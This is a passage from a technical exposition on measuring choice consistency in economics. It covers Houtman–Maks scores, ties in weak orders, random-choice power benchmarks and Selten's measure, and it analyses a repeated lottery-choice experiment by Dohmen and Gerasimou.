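If an experiment shows each pair of options at most once, we can draw each choice as an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. Some strict order fits all the choices if and only if the arrows contain no cycle. Dropping an observation removes one arrow, so the Houtman–Maks score is the smallest number of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. Allowing ties does not lower the score under the exact standard, because an order that ties two options does not fit a choice between them.

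Computer scientists call this the *minimum feedback arc set* problem. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that it is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Any collection of arrows with at most one between any two options could be somebody's choices, so computing the Houtman–Maks score is at least as hard as this problem. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that the problem remains NP-hard even when the person is shown every pair.

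NP-hardness describes how computing time grows in the worst cases as options are added, so it does not make a problem with seven options difficult. Most experiments on choice from menus use fewer than ten. In 1984 Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt used integer programming to solve a closely related problem, ordering up to 60 sectors of an economy by who supplies whom.

The search becomes difficult sooner when the explanations are more complicated than a single ordering. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) studied people who might overlook some of the options on a menu. Each explanation combines a strict order with the set of options the person noticed in each menu. With only four options and 11 menus, there are 630,118,440 combinations.

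Their method, *constraint programming*, alternates between trying a value and deducing what it rules out. In the fruit example, suppose the solver tries keeping both {a, b} and {b, c}. These require a ∼ b and b ≻ c, so a ≻ c follows, and the solver can skip every ordering that puts the cherries level with the apple or above it. On data from people choosing among four knitted dresses, the calculations for the overlooked-options model took less than a tenth of a second per person on average. Finding the best strict orders for people choosing among five ponchos took about 0.04 seconds. These times show how well the method handles many candidate explanations for small sets of options, but not how it would perform with 30 or 40 options.

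### What Prest computes

Prest is a free, open-source desktop program with a graphical interface, so people can run these calculations without writing their own code. The analysis can begin with the raw list of menus and choices (Gerasimou and Tejiščák 2018, *Prest*). The program can merge repeated choices from the same menu and accepts data in which people chose several options at once.

Prest then offers two kinds of consistency check. One counts violations of conditions such as the weak axiom and the congruence axiom, by drawing arrows between options and listing the cycles. The other finds the best-fitting preferences by exhaustive search. For each model the user selects, the program generates every possible version, such as every weak order, and counts the person's choices that conflict with each one. The lowest count is the model's *distance score*, which for weak orders is the Houtman–Maks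 score with ties. The user can apply the same procedure to models in which preferences are incomplete, people postpone a choice, or one option is the status quo.

The program can also calculate the swaps index for single choices, simulate people who choose at random, and draw each recovered ordering as a diagram. The replication files for *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, published in May 2026, include the Prest workspaces and these diagrams, so other researchers can inspect the individual orderings behind the averages.

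Prest uses exhaustive search, which limits the number of options it can handle. Gerasimou suggests constraint solvers such as Gecode and Z3 for much larger sets. For purchases at given prices, where there is no short list of orderings to try, Prest calculates upper and lower bounds on the Houtman–Maks score and reports an exact score only if the bounds are equal.

### When several orderings fit equally well

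If the data include every pair and a weak order fits perfectly under the exact standard, it is the only one that does, because each pair's acceptable set determines how its two options compare. Otherwise, several weak orders may tie for the best fit because some menus are missing or some choices conflict.

Suppose the only observation is that a person chose x from {x, y, z}. Three weak orders fit under the exact standard: x ≻ y ≻ z, x ≻ z ≻ y and x ≻ y ∼ z. All three rank x first, but y and z can be ranked either way or tied. If the only observation is instead one option chosen from a full set of seven, 4,683 weak orders fit, one for each way of ranking the six rejected options.

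Conflicting choices can also produce several minimizers. Suppose a person chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a, and no other pairs appear in the data. Dropping any one of the five choices leaves a chain that ranks all five options, so there are five minimizers, each with a score of 1. No pair of options has the same ranking in all five. If the experiment had also shown the other five pairs, and the person had chosen the option that comes earlier in the alphabet each time, only a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e would have a score of 1, and the one choice it contradicts would be e over a.

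In experiments with many menus, the best-fitting ordering is usually unique. Gerasimou looked at participants whose choices departed from some model of complete or incomplete preferences on at most 10 of 50 menus. On average, 1.15 preference orderings fitted equally well for people who had to choose, and 1.06 for people who could postpone a choice. Among people whose choices no strict order fitted perfectly, Akgün and Gerasimou found averages of 1.51 best-fitting strict orders for the dresses and 1.57 for the ponchos. The median was 1 in every group. Allowing ties would not have added any best-fitting orderings for the dresses or ponchos, because each person chose once from every pair, so breaking a tie in the right direction always matches at least one more menu. Some people still have several best-fitting orderings, and the median does not help an analyst studying one of them.

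### Reporting what the minimizers share

The analyst should report every minimizer, or at least their number, along with the comparisons on which they all agree. For the fruit choices, the comparisons are:

| Pair | In b ≻ a ≻ c | In a ∼ b ≻ c | Shared conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | b ≻ a | a ∼ b | b ≽ a |
| a and c | a ≻ c | a ≻ c | a ≻ c |
| b and c | b ≻ c | b ≻ c | b ≻ c |

The banana is at least as good as the apple, and both are better than the cherries. The data leave open whether the banana is strictly better than the apple.

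The shared "at least as good as" comparisons are always transitive because each minimizer is transitive, but they may leave some pairs unranked. An unranked pair reflects the limits of the data, not an incomplete preference. In the example with x, y and z, the person may know how y and z compare, but the analyst has never offered a choice between them.

A majority vote among the minimizers is not a safe way to fill the gaps, because it can reproduce the cycle in the original choices. In the example with five conflicting choices, four of the five minimizers rank a above b, four rank b above c, and so on round to e above a.

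When there are too many minimizers to list, the integer program can find the comparisons they all share. The analyst solves it once to find the lowest score, then adds a constraint that fixes the number of dropped menus at that score. To test whether x is at least as good as y in every minimizer, the analyst sets r(x, y) to 0 and solves again. If there is no solution, every minimizer has x ≽ y. Testing every comparison takes 42 further runs for seven options and 90 for ten. To list the minimizers, the analyst adds a *blocking constraint* after each solution, which requires later solutions to differ from that one in at least one comparison.

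### Preferring more ties or fewer

An analyst who needs a single ordering might choose the minimizer with the fewest ties. For the fruit choices, that is b ≻ a ≻ c, which treats the choice of the apple from {a, b} as a mistake. The minimizer with the most ties is a ∼ b ≻ c, which attributes the apple not being chosen from {a, b, c} to chance, since that menu was shown only once. Each ordering fails to fit one menu, so their scores are equal, and choosing between them adds an assumption about whether mistakes or unobserved ties are more common.

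If the only observation is that a person chose x from {x, y, z}, choosing the best-fitting ordering with the most ties would select x ≻ y ∼ z. The analyst would then report that the person is indifferent between y and z, although the person has never chosen either. Choosing the one with the fewest ties would not give a single answer, because x ≻ y ≻ z and x ≻ z ≻ y both fit.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues faced a similar decision in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), which reports an experiment with headphones. An earlier version of the paper used participants' survey answers to add ties to their choices, partly to make the choices look as consistent as possible. The published version analyses only the original choices, because the researchers concluded that any way of adding ties would rely on assumptions. Akgün and Gerasimou do select among equally good explanations in their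 models of overlooked options, but they openly state their rule as an extra criterion. For a given ranking, they favour explanations in which the person noticed more of the options.

Merging discards evidence that can sometimes help. Assume again a slip rate of e and fair coin tosses between tied options. In the fruit example, the two choices from {a, b} have probability e × (1 − e) under b ≻ a ≻ c and 1/4 under a ∼ b ≻ c. The tie also halves the probability of choosing the banana from {a, b, c}. The tie is therefore the likelier explanation if e × (1 − e) is less than 1/8, which holds when the slip rate is below about 15%. A slip rate this low is also an assumption, but an experimenter can check it by measuring the rate.

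If the participant is still available, the simplest remedy is to show {a, b, c} a few more times. If they chose the apple at least once, it would join that menu's acceptable set, and a ∼ b ≻ c would then fit all four menus. Choosing the banana many times in a row would instead favour b ≻ a ≻ c.

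## Checking that the fit is not mere flexibility

A search over weak orders always returns a best-fitting ordering, even for someone who chose by tossing coins. A low Houtman–Maks score is therefore evidence of a real ordering only if people without one would rarely score as low. To check whether allowing ties has made low scores too easy to get, the analyst needs to know which choice patterns a weak order permits and how often people who choose in other ways would produce one of them.

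### Counting the permitted patterns

With three options, strict orders fit six of the eight possible patterns of single choices from the pairs. The other two are cycles. If the analyst instead has an acceptable set for each pair, each set can contain either option alone or both, which gives 3³ = 27 patterns, and weak orders fit 13 of them. With four options and all six pairs, strict orders fit 24 of 64 patterns of single choices, and weak orders fit 75 of 729 patterns of acceptable sets.

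Allowing ties more than doubles the number of patterns that fit: of the 27 patterns of acceptable sets for three options, weak orders permit 13 and strict orders permit 6. Weak orders look more demanding by the percentages, permitting 48% of patterns with three options and 10% with four, while strict orders permit 75% and 38%. But those percentages are not directly comparable, because they are calculated from different kinds of data.

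The count also treats all patterns as equally likely, but merging makes some far more likely than others. If a person chooses by coin flip and sees each pair five times, merging records a tie at each pair with probability 15/16. With three pairs, it records total indifference with probability (15/16)³ ≈ 82%. The other 12 weak orders have a combined probability of less than 1%.

| Options, all pairs shown | Share of patterns that fit a weak order | Chance that a coin-flipper fits one, after five showings and merging |
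|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 83% |
| 4 | 10% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 52% |

With five options, a perfect fit looks like a one-in-a-hundred event by the count, yet more than half of all coin-flippers would achieve it.

Larger menus make it much harder for a random chooser to pass as totally indifferent. On the nine pairs in the lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, a random chooser looks totally indifferent 56% of the time. Adding the four menus of three cuts this to 8%, because five random choices from a larger menu often miss an option. Adding the two menus of four cuts it to about 0.4%. These figures barely change if fitting any other weak order also counts as a success.

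Most of the power to rule out random choice comes from the larger menus, but they rule out real total indifference just as often, because someone who is indifferent among all the options and breaks every tie at random behaves exactly like someone choosing at random.

### The random-choice benchmark

Economists who study purchases have long compared real shoppers with simulated ones who choose at random. Bronars (1987) introduced the comparison in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, and Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain it in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. The analyst keeps the real budgets, draws a random affordable bundle from each, and checks whether the simulated purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The share of simulated shoppers who violate it is the *power* of the test. If almost none do, passing the test is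 very weak evidence that a real shopper has consistent preferences.

Andreoni and colleagues apply this to two experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and someone else. About 75% of random choosers violated the axiom, compared with 9% of participants. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 91% of random choosers violated the axiom, compared with 44% of participants.

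For repeated choices from menus, the simulation has to copy everything that happened to the real data.

1. For every showing of every menu, draw one option at random. If participants could postpone a choice, include that possibility.
2. Merge the simulated choices by the same rule as the real ones.
3. Find the best-fitting weak order and record its score.
4. Repeat this for, say, 10,000 simulated people, and find the share who score as low as the real participant.

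Skipping the second step gives the wrong cut-off. Dohmen and Gerasimou simulated random choosers for single rounds of 15 choices, which is the right comparison for single rounds but not for merged sets. In merged sets from their design, total indifference alone fits a coin-flipper with at most one miss in the 15 menus about 5% of the time, and with at most two misses about 20% of the time. These percentages are lower limits, because the search may find an ordering that fits better. A merged score of 2 out of 15 is therefore weak evidence that a participant has a stable ordering.

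Uniformly random choice is also an easy benchmark to beat, and Andreoni and colleagues object that it ignores what people actually choose. If budgets cross far from the bundles people like, real shoppers will almost never violate the axiom, whether or not they have stable preferences, while random shoppers may violate it often. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial participants by drawing each choice from those that real participants made on the same budget. In one of their examples, with two people and two budgets, the artificial participants violate the axiom 25% of the time. In another, with the same budgets but different choices, they never do. Bronars's method gives about 12% in both.

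The same idea works with menus. Few people choose a plainly worse lottery, so a simulated person who often does so is a weak benchmark. The analyst can instead build each artificial participant from real choices, taking all five choices on one menu from one randomly selected participant, all five on the next menu from another, and so on. This preserves each option's popularity and the amount of switching, but removes the connection between menus that a stable ordering would create. The comparison fails when everyone has the same ordering, because the artificial participants will then be as consistent as the real ones.

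In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) use random behaviour as the null hypothesis. They count a consumer as approximately rational only if the data provide enough evidence against randomness, whereas under the usual test a consumer counts as rational unless the data contain a violation.

### Selten's measure

A theory that permits more patterns will fit more people. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, analyses a simple way to correct for this:

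m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly and a is the share of all possible outcomes that it permits. A theory that permits everything has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores 0. Total indifference under the permissive standard is such a theory.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied the measure to tests on consumers, where passing may be strong evidence for the theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. In the experiment above on dividing money, 91% of participants passed, compared with 25% of random choosers, so the measure is 0.66. In the experiment on risk, 56% of participants passed, compared with 9% of random choosers, so the measure is 0.47.

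For weak orders, the result depends heavily on how the analyst calculates a. Suppose 100 people each see every pair of three options five times. After merging, 40 fit a strict order, 30 fit an ordering with exactly one tied pair, 10 look indifferent among all three, and 20 fit no ordering.

| Theory | r | a, by counting patterns | m | a, by simulating coin-flippers | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
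| Strict orders | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.40 |
| All weak orders | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Weak orders other than total indifference | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.006 | 0.69 |

Weak orders do best by counting, but slightly worse than chance against the simulated benchmark, because random choosers would fit them more often than the participants did. This result comes almost entirely from one ordering, total indifference. Without it, the remaining weak orders do far better than strict orders alone. It therefore makes sense to report totally indifferent participants separately, since their choices look the same as random ones, and to judge the theory on participants who show at least one strict preference.

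Selten also considered the ratio r/a and the fraction (r − a)/(1 − a), and proved that only the difference r − a satisfies a set of plausible axioms. The ratio strongly favours narrow theories. In the example, strict orders would score about 18 times as high on the ratio as the theory in the last row, even though they do not fit 30 people whom that theory fits.

The 30 people with one tied pair may not be indifferent, even though the sample passes more often than coin-flippers would. People who have strict orders but choose against them 5% of the time can produce the same pattern. With five showings of each of three pairs, 46% of them show the correct strict order. For another 27%, merging creates a false tie between neighbouring options, and the result is a valid weak order. About 1% look totally indifferent. Allowing ties therefore raises the pass rate from 46% to 75% in a group where nobody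 is indifferent. A mix of 88 such people and 12 coin-flippers would produce, on average, 41 people with a strict order, 24 with one tied pair and 11 who look totally indifferent, which is close to the results in the example.

To check whether the ties reflect real indifference, an analyst should simulate choosers who have strict preferences but make errors at the measured rate, as well as random choosers.

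### Predicting choices that the analyst set aside

The analyst can also fit the ordering to some of the choices and test it on the rest. This guards against *overfitting*, which means matching accidents in the data that will not recur. But total indifference is consistent with any new choice too, so held-out choices can count against it only if the analyst turns each ordering into choice probabilities.

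The model used earlier to set the penalty for ties does this. It treats a choice between tied options as a fair coin flip and assumes a fixed slip rate when one option is strictly preferred. The table gives the probability of one particular sequence of five held-out choices. The larger number is how many of those choices went to the option that the strict order ranks first.

| Split | Strict preference, 10% slips | Tie |
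|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.590 | 0.031 |
| 4–1 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| 3–2 | 0.007 | 0.031 |

A 4–1 split is about twice as likely under a strict preference as under a tie, although merging would record a tie. A 3–2 split is more than four times as likely under a tie as under a strict preference. If people slip less than about 3.6% of the time, a tie becomes the likelier explanation of a 4–1 split, so the analyst has to fix the slip rate beforehand or estimate it from the choices used for fitting.

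Choices from one pair seldom do much to distinguish the orderings, but the probabilities multiply across pairs. Suppose three orderings remain after fitting, and the held-out choices are x twice and y three times from {x, y}, y five times from {y, z}, and x five times from {x, z}.

| Ordering | Probability of the held-out choices |
|---|---|
| x ≻ y ≻ z | 0.0003 |
| x ∼ y ≻ z | 0.0109 |
| x ∼ y ∼ z | 0.00003 |

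The ordering with one tie makes these choices about 39 times as likely as the strict order does, and about 357 times as likely as total indifference does. Total indifference fits poorly because it gives y only an even chance of beating z each time, and y won all five times.

The choices the analyst holds out determine what the test can show. Holding out later showings of the same menus tests whether a person who switched between x and y keeps switching. Holding out the larger menus tests whether an ordering recovered from pairs carries over to new decisions. For example, if x ∼ y ≻ z is right, then over several showings of {x, y, z} the person should sometimes choose x, sometimes y, and hardly ever z.

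An experimenter who can compute the orderings during the session can run an even better test by showing new menus on which the candidate orderings disagree. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, did this with 203 people who chose investment portfolios. They estimated each person's preferences with two methods. One minimized the distance between the predicted and chosen portfolios, and the other minimized how much the budgets would have to shrink to reconcile the choices with the preferences. Each person then chose between pairs of portfolios that the two sets of estimates ranked in opposite ways. The budget method predicted about 54% of these choices, a statistically significant but small lead. This suggests that two reasonable recoveries can be hard to tell apart even with questions designed to separate them.

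Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that held-out prediction distinguishes a real fit from overfitting but not a precise theory from a permissive one, because the analyst still uses data to pick which version of the theory to test. Given data on enough choices, a theory that permits almost anything can predict well.

### Putting a price on each extra preference

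Instead of allowing ties, an analyst could explain inconsistent choices by giving the person several strict orders and letting different ones apply on different occasions. This creates a similar danger, since enough orders will explain any data. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes choosing the number of orders k that minimizes

k + λ × (number of choices that none of the k orders explains).

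An order explains a choice if it ranks the chosen option above everything else on the menu. With weight λ, an extra order is worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. If λ is small enough, the method always uses one order and counts the choices that order doesn't explain as mistakes, as the original Houtman–Maks method does. If λ is greater than 1, it adds orders until every choice is explained, as Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed in 2002.

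Liang illustrates the method with diners choosing among ten dishes. When frog legs are also on the menu, the diners infer that the chef is good and mostly choose dishes that are hard to cook. Otherwise they mostly choose easy ones. The best single preference order leaves 53% of choices unexplained, two orders leave 7% and three leave 4%. Explaining essentially all the choices takes six orders, most of which describe only noise. With 1,000 choices, the formula selects two orders for any penalty λ between about 33 and 464 choices per order. This range is wide, so the answer does not depend on a finely tuned λ.

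Liang proves that, given enough data and a suitable λ, the method recovers the true number of orders with high probability if mistakes are rare, the orders are few, and they lead to sufficiently different choices. The last condition matters even without mistakes. If someone alternates among a ≻ b ≻ c, a ≻ c ≻ b and c ≻ b ≻ a, either the first or the last order can explain each choice, so no amount of data can reveal the second order.

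The theorem covers only strict orders, so a tie between x and y would appear as two orders that differ only in how they rank x and y. Like total indifference, any strict order and its reverse can together explain every possible choice between two options. Only larger menus can reveal choices that these two orders don't explain, since neither puts the middle option of three first. An experiment that offers only pairs therefore cannot show that a person has more than two orders.

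### Measuring how much a theory rules out

Counting the patterns a model permits does not measure how far an excluded pattern is from the permitted ones. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares two models that each allow half of all possible patterns. They are equally restrictive by this count, even though only one captures a clear regularity.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure a model's flexibility by how closely it can fit random data. They generate data sets that are random except that they obey a few basic rules, such as people preferring more money to less, and fit the model to each one. They divide the model's error by the error of a naive rule with no adjustable parameters, and call the average of these ratios the model's *restrictiveness*. A value near 0 means that the model can fit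 almost anything, and a value near 1 means that it does hardly better than the naive rule on random data. They pair this with *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data, and a good model scores high on both.

Their first application was cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities when they evaluate gambles. A version with only three adjustable parameters predicted the amounts of money people considered equivalent to gambles almost as well as possible. But it also fitted random answers well, and the 2025 paper reports its restrictiveness as 0.28. This flexibility would not have been apparent from the number of parameters.

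For a weak order, the natural error is the number of menus missed, and total indifference can serve as the naive rule. Take three pairs. If all 27 patterns of acceptable sets are equally likely, the best weak order misses 0.52 pairs on average and total indifference misses 2, so the ratio of the averages is 0.26. If each set instead merges the choices from five coin flips, the averages fall to 0.17 and 0.19, and the ratio rises to 0.91. The higher ratio makes weak orders seem much more restrictive in the second case, although they fit 83% of the simulated people, compared with 48% of the patterns in the first. The ratio is high only because total indifference already fits most coin-flippers, so the other orderings can improve on it very little. An analyst should therefore report the average number of misses as well as the ratio.

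The choice of random data matters in large experiments too. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, connect restrictiveness to *Rademacher complexity*, a computer science measure of how closely a model can match coin-flip noise. They show that as the number of observations grows, many models that make testable predictions all fit this noise badly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. They propose generating data that one rival theory can explain and the other cannot. To compare strict with weak orders, an analyst could simulate people with a few real ties and measure how badly the best strict orders fit their choices, then simulate people with strict preferences who sometimes make mistakes and count the ties the method reports.

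## A test with repeated choices between lotteries

Davidson and Marschak did not test their warning about indifference. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote it at the start of their lottery study and ask how far it holds when an analyst infers ties by an explicit rule. They wanted to know whether people who make different choices from the same menu might simply be indifferent, and whether people become more consistent with practice. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers below come from the April 2025 version of their paper.

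### Seven lotteries and fifteen menus

The experiment ran in laboratories at St Andrews and Bonn between January 2022 and May 2023. It produced usable data from 308 people, who chose among seven lotteries with prizes in pounds or euros.

| Lottery | Chances of each prize | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% nothing, 60% £10, 30% £20 | £12 |
| A2 | 20% nothing, 50% £10, 30% £20 | £11 |
| B1 | 25% nothing, 30% £10, 45% £20 | £12 |
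| B2 | 25% nothing, 40% £9, 35% £24 | £12 |
| C1 | 62.5% nothing, 15% £10, 22.5% £20 | £6 |
| C2 | 62.5% nothing, 20% £9, 17.5% £24 | £6 |
| D | 15% nothing, 50% £10, 35% £20 | £12 |

A1 and D *dominate* A2, which is more likely to pay nothing and no more likely to pay £20, so choosing A2 over either is almost certainly a mistake. A1, D and B1 have the same average prize, but A1 is the safest and B1 the riskiest. A risk-averse person ranks them A1 ≻ D ≻ B1, a risk-seeking person reverses that ranking, and a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, is indifferent among the three.

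B1 and B2 are harder to compare, because neither is safer in every respect. C1 and C2 are the same two lotteries with half the chance of winning anything. Under *expected utility theory*, people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, so they must rank C1 and C2 the same way as B1 and B2. Economists call this requirement *independence*.

Nine of the 15 menus were pairs: {A1, A2}, {A2, D}, {C1, C2} and all six pairs from A1, B1, B2 and D. Four menus had three lotteries: {A1, A2, C1}, {A1, A2, C2}, {A1, B1, B2} and {B1, B2, D}. The last two had four: {A1, A2, C1, C2} and {A1, B1, B2, D}. Each person saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions, without learning any lottery's outcome along the way.

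At the end, the computer selected one decision at random and the person played the chosen lottery for real money. People could also answer "I'm not choosing now", but if the computer then selected that decision, they had to choose on the spot and pay a fee of 50 pence or cents. Since each decision had a 1 in 75 chance of selection, deferring cost less than a penny on average. Yet people deferred in only 486 of 23,100 decisions, and 192 of those deferrals came from the menu {C1, C2}. An indifferent person could have avoided the fee by picking either lottery, so Dohmen and Gerasimou attribute deferrals to difficult comparisons.

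### From 75 choices to 15 acceptable sets

Dohmen and Gerasimou applied the simple merging rule to each menu. In their example, a person sees {A1, A2} five times, defers the first time, and then chooses A2, A1, A2 and A1. The merged set is {A1, A2}. The deferral does not affect this result, because the merged set is empty only if the person defers all five times.

They then computed the Houtman–Maks score with ties for each person's 15 merged sets. The score is 1 in the earlier case, where a person accepts both A1 and A2 from two menus but only A1 from {A1, A2, C1, C2}.

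The example also shows that this test places few restrictions on what a person prefers, since a tie between A1 and A2 passes even though A1 dominates A2. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore ran a stricter test for expected utility, which requires a perfect weak order and adds three conditions. The person must never choose a dominated lottery from a pair, must satisfy independence, and must show the same attitude to risk in {A1, D}, {B1, D} and {A1, B1}.

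### How many people fitted an ordering

| Merged choices fit | Strict preferences only | With ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak order, all 15 menus | 34 | 46 | 80 (26%) |
| Expected utility, nine pairs only | 36 | 33 | 69 (22%) |
| Expected utility, all 15 menus | 32 | 21 | 53 (17%) |

A weak order perfectly fitted the choices of 80 people across all 75 decisions. A strict order fitted only 34 of them, so an analyst who allowed only strict orders would have classed the other 46 as irrational. Chance can't explain this result, since someone choosing at random from these menus would pass about 0.4% of the time. Of the 53 people who fitted expected utility, 52 were risk-averse and one was risk-neutral.

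The choices of the other 228 people fitted no weak order, even with ties. The merged choices of 71.5% of participants violated the weak axiom, and about half violated transitivity. Half violated *contraction consistency*, which requires a lottery acceptable in a menu to remain acceptable when other lotteries are removed.

No one's merged choices formed a strict cycle among three pairs. This is weaker evidence of transitivity than it sounds, because a strict cycle in merged data requires a person to choose p over q, q over r and r over p without ever choosing the other way. Within single rounds, people violated transitivity in 430 of 7,700 cases (5.6%) across five sets of three lotteries and five rounds, counting both cycles and some deferrals. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time. The violation rate was lowest, at 1.2%, for A1, D and A2, where two of the three comparisons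 involve a dominated lottery. It was highest, at 8.8%, for A1, D and B1, which have the same average prize. Davidson and Marschak also found cycles most often among wagers of nearly equal value.

### Why ties did not take over

In the narrow sense, these results count against the warning, because indifference could not explain most people's choices. Total indifference was rarer still. It would require a person to choose A2 at least once from each of the pairs {A1, A2} and {A2, D}, but 282 of the 308 people never chose A2 from either pair.

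The results depended in large part on the exact standard, which can keep a single mistake from creating a tie in the recovered ordering. Suppose someone takes A2 from {A1, A2} in the first round by mistake, but otherwise always chooses according to a strict order with A1 ≻ D ≻ A2. Under the permissive standard, that mistake would tie A1, D and A2, along with anything ranked between them. Under the exact standard, a tie between A1 and A2 would conflict with the choices from the three larger menus that contain both, where the person chose only A1. The best-fitting order therefore keeps A1 above A2 and has no ties, although it fails to match the choices from one menu.

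The menus also helped, because they included dominated lotteries, which even indifferent people have reason to reject. Lotteries that were all close in value would have been a harder test of the warning.

Merging still produces many ties. Between the first and last rounds alone, people switched lotteries 494 times in the nine pairs, or about 1.6 times per person, and merging recorded both lotteries as acceptable each time. Most of the people affected then failed the test because their apparent ties conflicted with their other choices. Davidson and Marschak were therefore right to doubt that every reversal is a tie, although the exact standard avoids the conclusion that people are indifferent between all the lotteries.

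Their own approach, which uses choice probabilities, makes the same people look much more consistent. If the share of five showings in which a participant chose a lottery is used as the probability of choosing it, 90% of participants satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 50% satisfied the strong version. This measure is less sensitive to an occasional stray choice, and it ignores the larger menus.

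### Ties that no other menu could contradict

The main evidence for indifference comes from the 46 people whose choices fitted an ordering only if it included ties. Of these, 21 also fitted expected utility, and the most common orderings that Dohmen and Gerasimou report show which lotteries these 21 tied. One was the risk-neutral person. The other 20 all fitted an ordering in which the only ties were between B1 and B2 and between C1 and C2.

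These ties are plausible, since the lotteries in each pair have the same average prize and neither is obviously better, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted them. Every larger menu containing both B1 and B2 also contains A1 or D, and the only larger menu containing both C1 and C2 also contains A1. A risk-averse person who ranks A1 and D above the B lotteries never has to choose between B1 and B2 in a larger menu, so any switching between them counts as a consistent tie.

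Suppose someone strictly prefers B1 to B2 and C1 to C2, but chooses the worse lottery one time in five because the comparison is hard. If they never err on the other menus, a weak order always fits their merged choices. With five showings of each pair, they appear indifferent in both pairs 45% of the time, in one pair 44% of the time, and in neither 11% of the time. A tie in only one pair violates independence and so fails the test for expected utility, but the test can't detect the errors when they produce ties in both pairs.

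The results from shorter periods are another reason for caution. If the 20 people had tossed fair coins in both pairs throughout, five or six of them should have shown both ties within any two rounds. When Dohmen and Gerasimou merged only the first two rounds, they found just one expected-utility maximizer with a tie, between B2 and D. In the last two rounds they found two, both with a tie between A1 and B2, so no expected-utility maximizer tied B1 with B2 in either period. The numbers are small, but they fit people changing their minds once during the experiment better than people tossing a coin each time.

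The design also hid ties in the larger menus. A risk-neutral person is indifferent among A1, D, B1 and B2, and between C1 and C2. To pass the merged test, this person must choose both lotteries at least once in seven pairs, all three in two menus, and all four in {A1, B1, B2, D}. With random tie-breaking and no mistakes, the chance of doing so in five showings is

(15/16)^7 × (150/243)^2 × (240/1,024) ≈ 5.7%.

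We would therefore expect the test to find one risk-neutral person if the sample contained about 18. Dohmen and Gerasimou looked for more by analysing the first two rounds and the last two separately. They found none, but they could not have found any, because two choices can never reveal a tie among three or four lotteries. Some of the intransitive choices among A1, D and B1 may well come from risk-neutral people whom the merged test rejected.

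### Ties or corrected mistakes

If people switched only because they were indifferent, they should have been about as consistent at the start as at the end. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested each round of 15 decisions separately, using strict orders.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who fit a strict order | 106 | 129 | 143 | 161 | 177 |
| People who fit expected utility | 74 | 85 | 99 | 111 | 123 |
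| People who violate the weak axiom | 186 | 151 | 137 | 119 | 97 |
| Average seconds per decision | 20.7 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The share of participants whose choices fitted a strict order rose from 34% to 57.5%, although nobody received feedback. Deferrals stayed between 95 and 100 per round.

Some of the early choices were clearly mistakes. The number of people who violated dominance fell from 21 to 9. In the choice between A1 and A2, 15 people chose different lotteries in the first and last rounds. When asked afterwards, 13 of them said they preferred the one they had chosen last.

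Dohmen and Gerasimou asked the same question about every pair in which a person's first and last choices differed, without saying which choice had come first. People named their last choice 71% of the time and their first choice 25.5% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know. One might expect an indifferent person to name each lottery equally often. But the question did not offer "equally good" as an answer, and people may have named their most recent choice because they remembered it. An indifferent person who gradually settled on one lottery out of habit would also have looked more consistent over time.

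Comparing the first two rounds with the last two helps to separate the explanations. A weak order fitted the merged choices of 86 people in the first two rounds and 135 in the last two. The number of these people who needed ties barely changed, from 29 to 27, while the number whose choices fitted strict preferences alone rose from 57 to 108. The improvement therefore came entirely from people who chose the same lottery both times.

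Merging all five rounds keeps early mistakes in the data. In the last round, 177 people's choices fitted a strict order, but only 80 people's choices fitted a weak order over the whole experiment. At least 97 people therefore made consistent choices in the last round but failed the merged test. Dohmen and Gerasimou recommend giving more weight to later choices while also allowing for indifference. These aims conflict, because the last round alone cannot show a tie, and the last two rounds show one only half the time if a person chooses between two lotteries by tossing a fair coin.

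### Random utility and response times

Random utility models can also explain switching without ties, if the person draws a new strict ranking for each decision. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested two conditions that such a person must meet: they never defer, and adding lotteries to a menu never makes them more likely to choose one that was already there. Sixty-eight people met both conditions, including 65 of the 80 who fitted a weak order. So for most of the people whose switching can be explained by indifference, random utility is also a possible explanation.

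Part of this overlap is trivial. Someone who chooses the same lottery from a menu every time fits both models, since always drawing the same ranking is a special case of drawing one at random. Of the 80 people, 34 never switched lotteries. Fifteen failed the random-utility conditions, so at least 19 of the 65 who met them never switched. The choice between the two explanations matters for the rest of the 65, who number at least 31.

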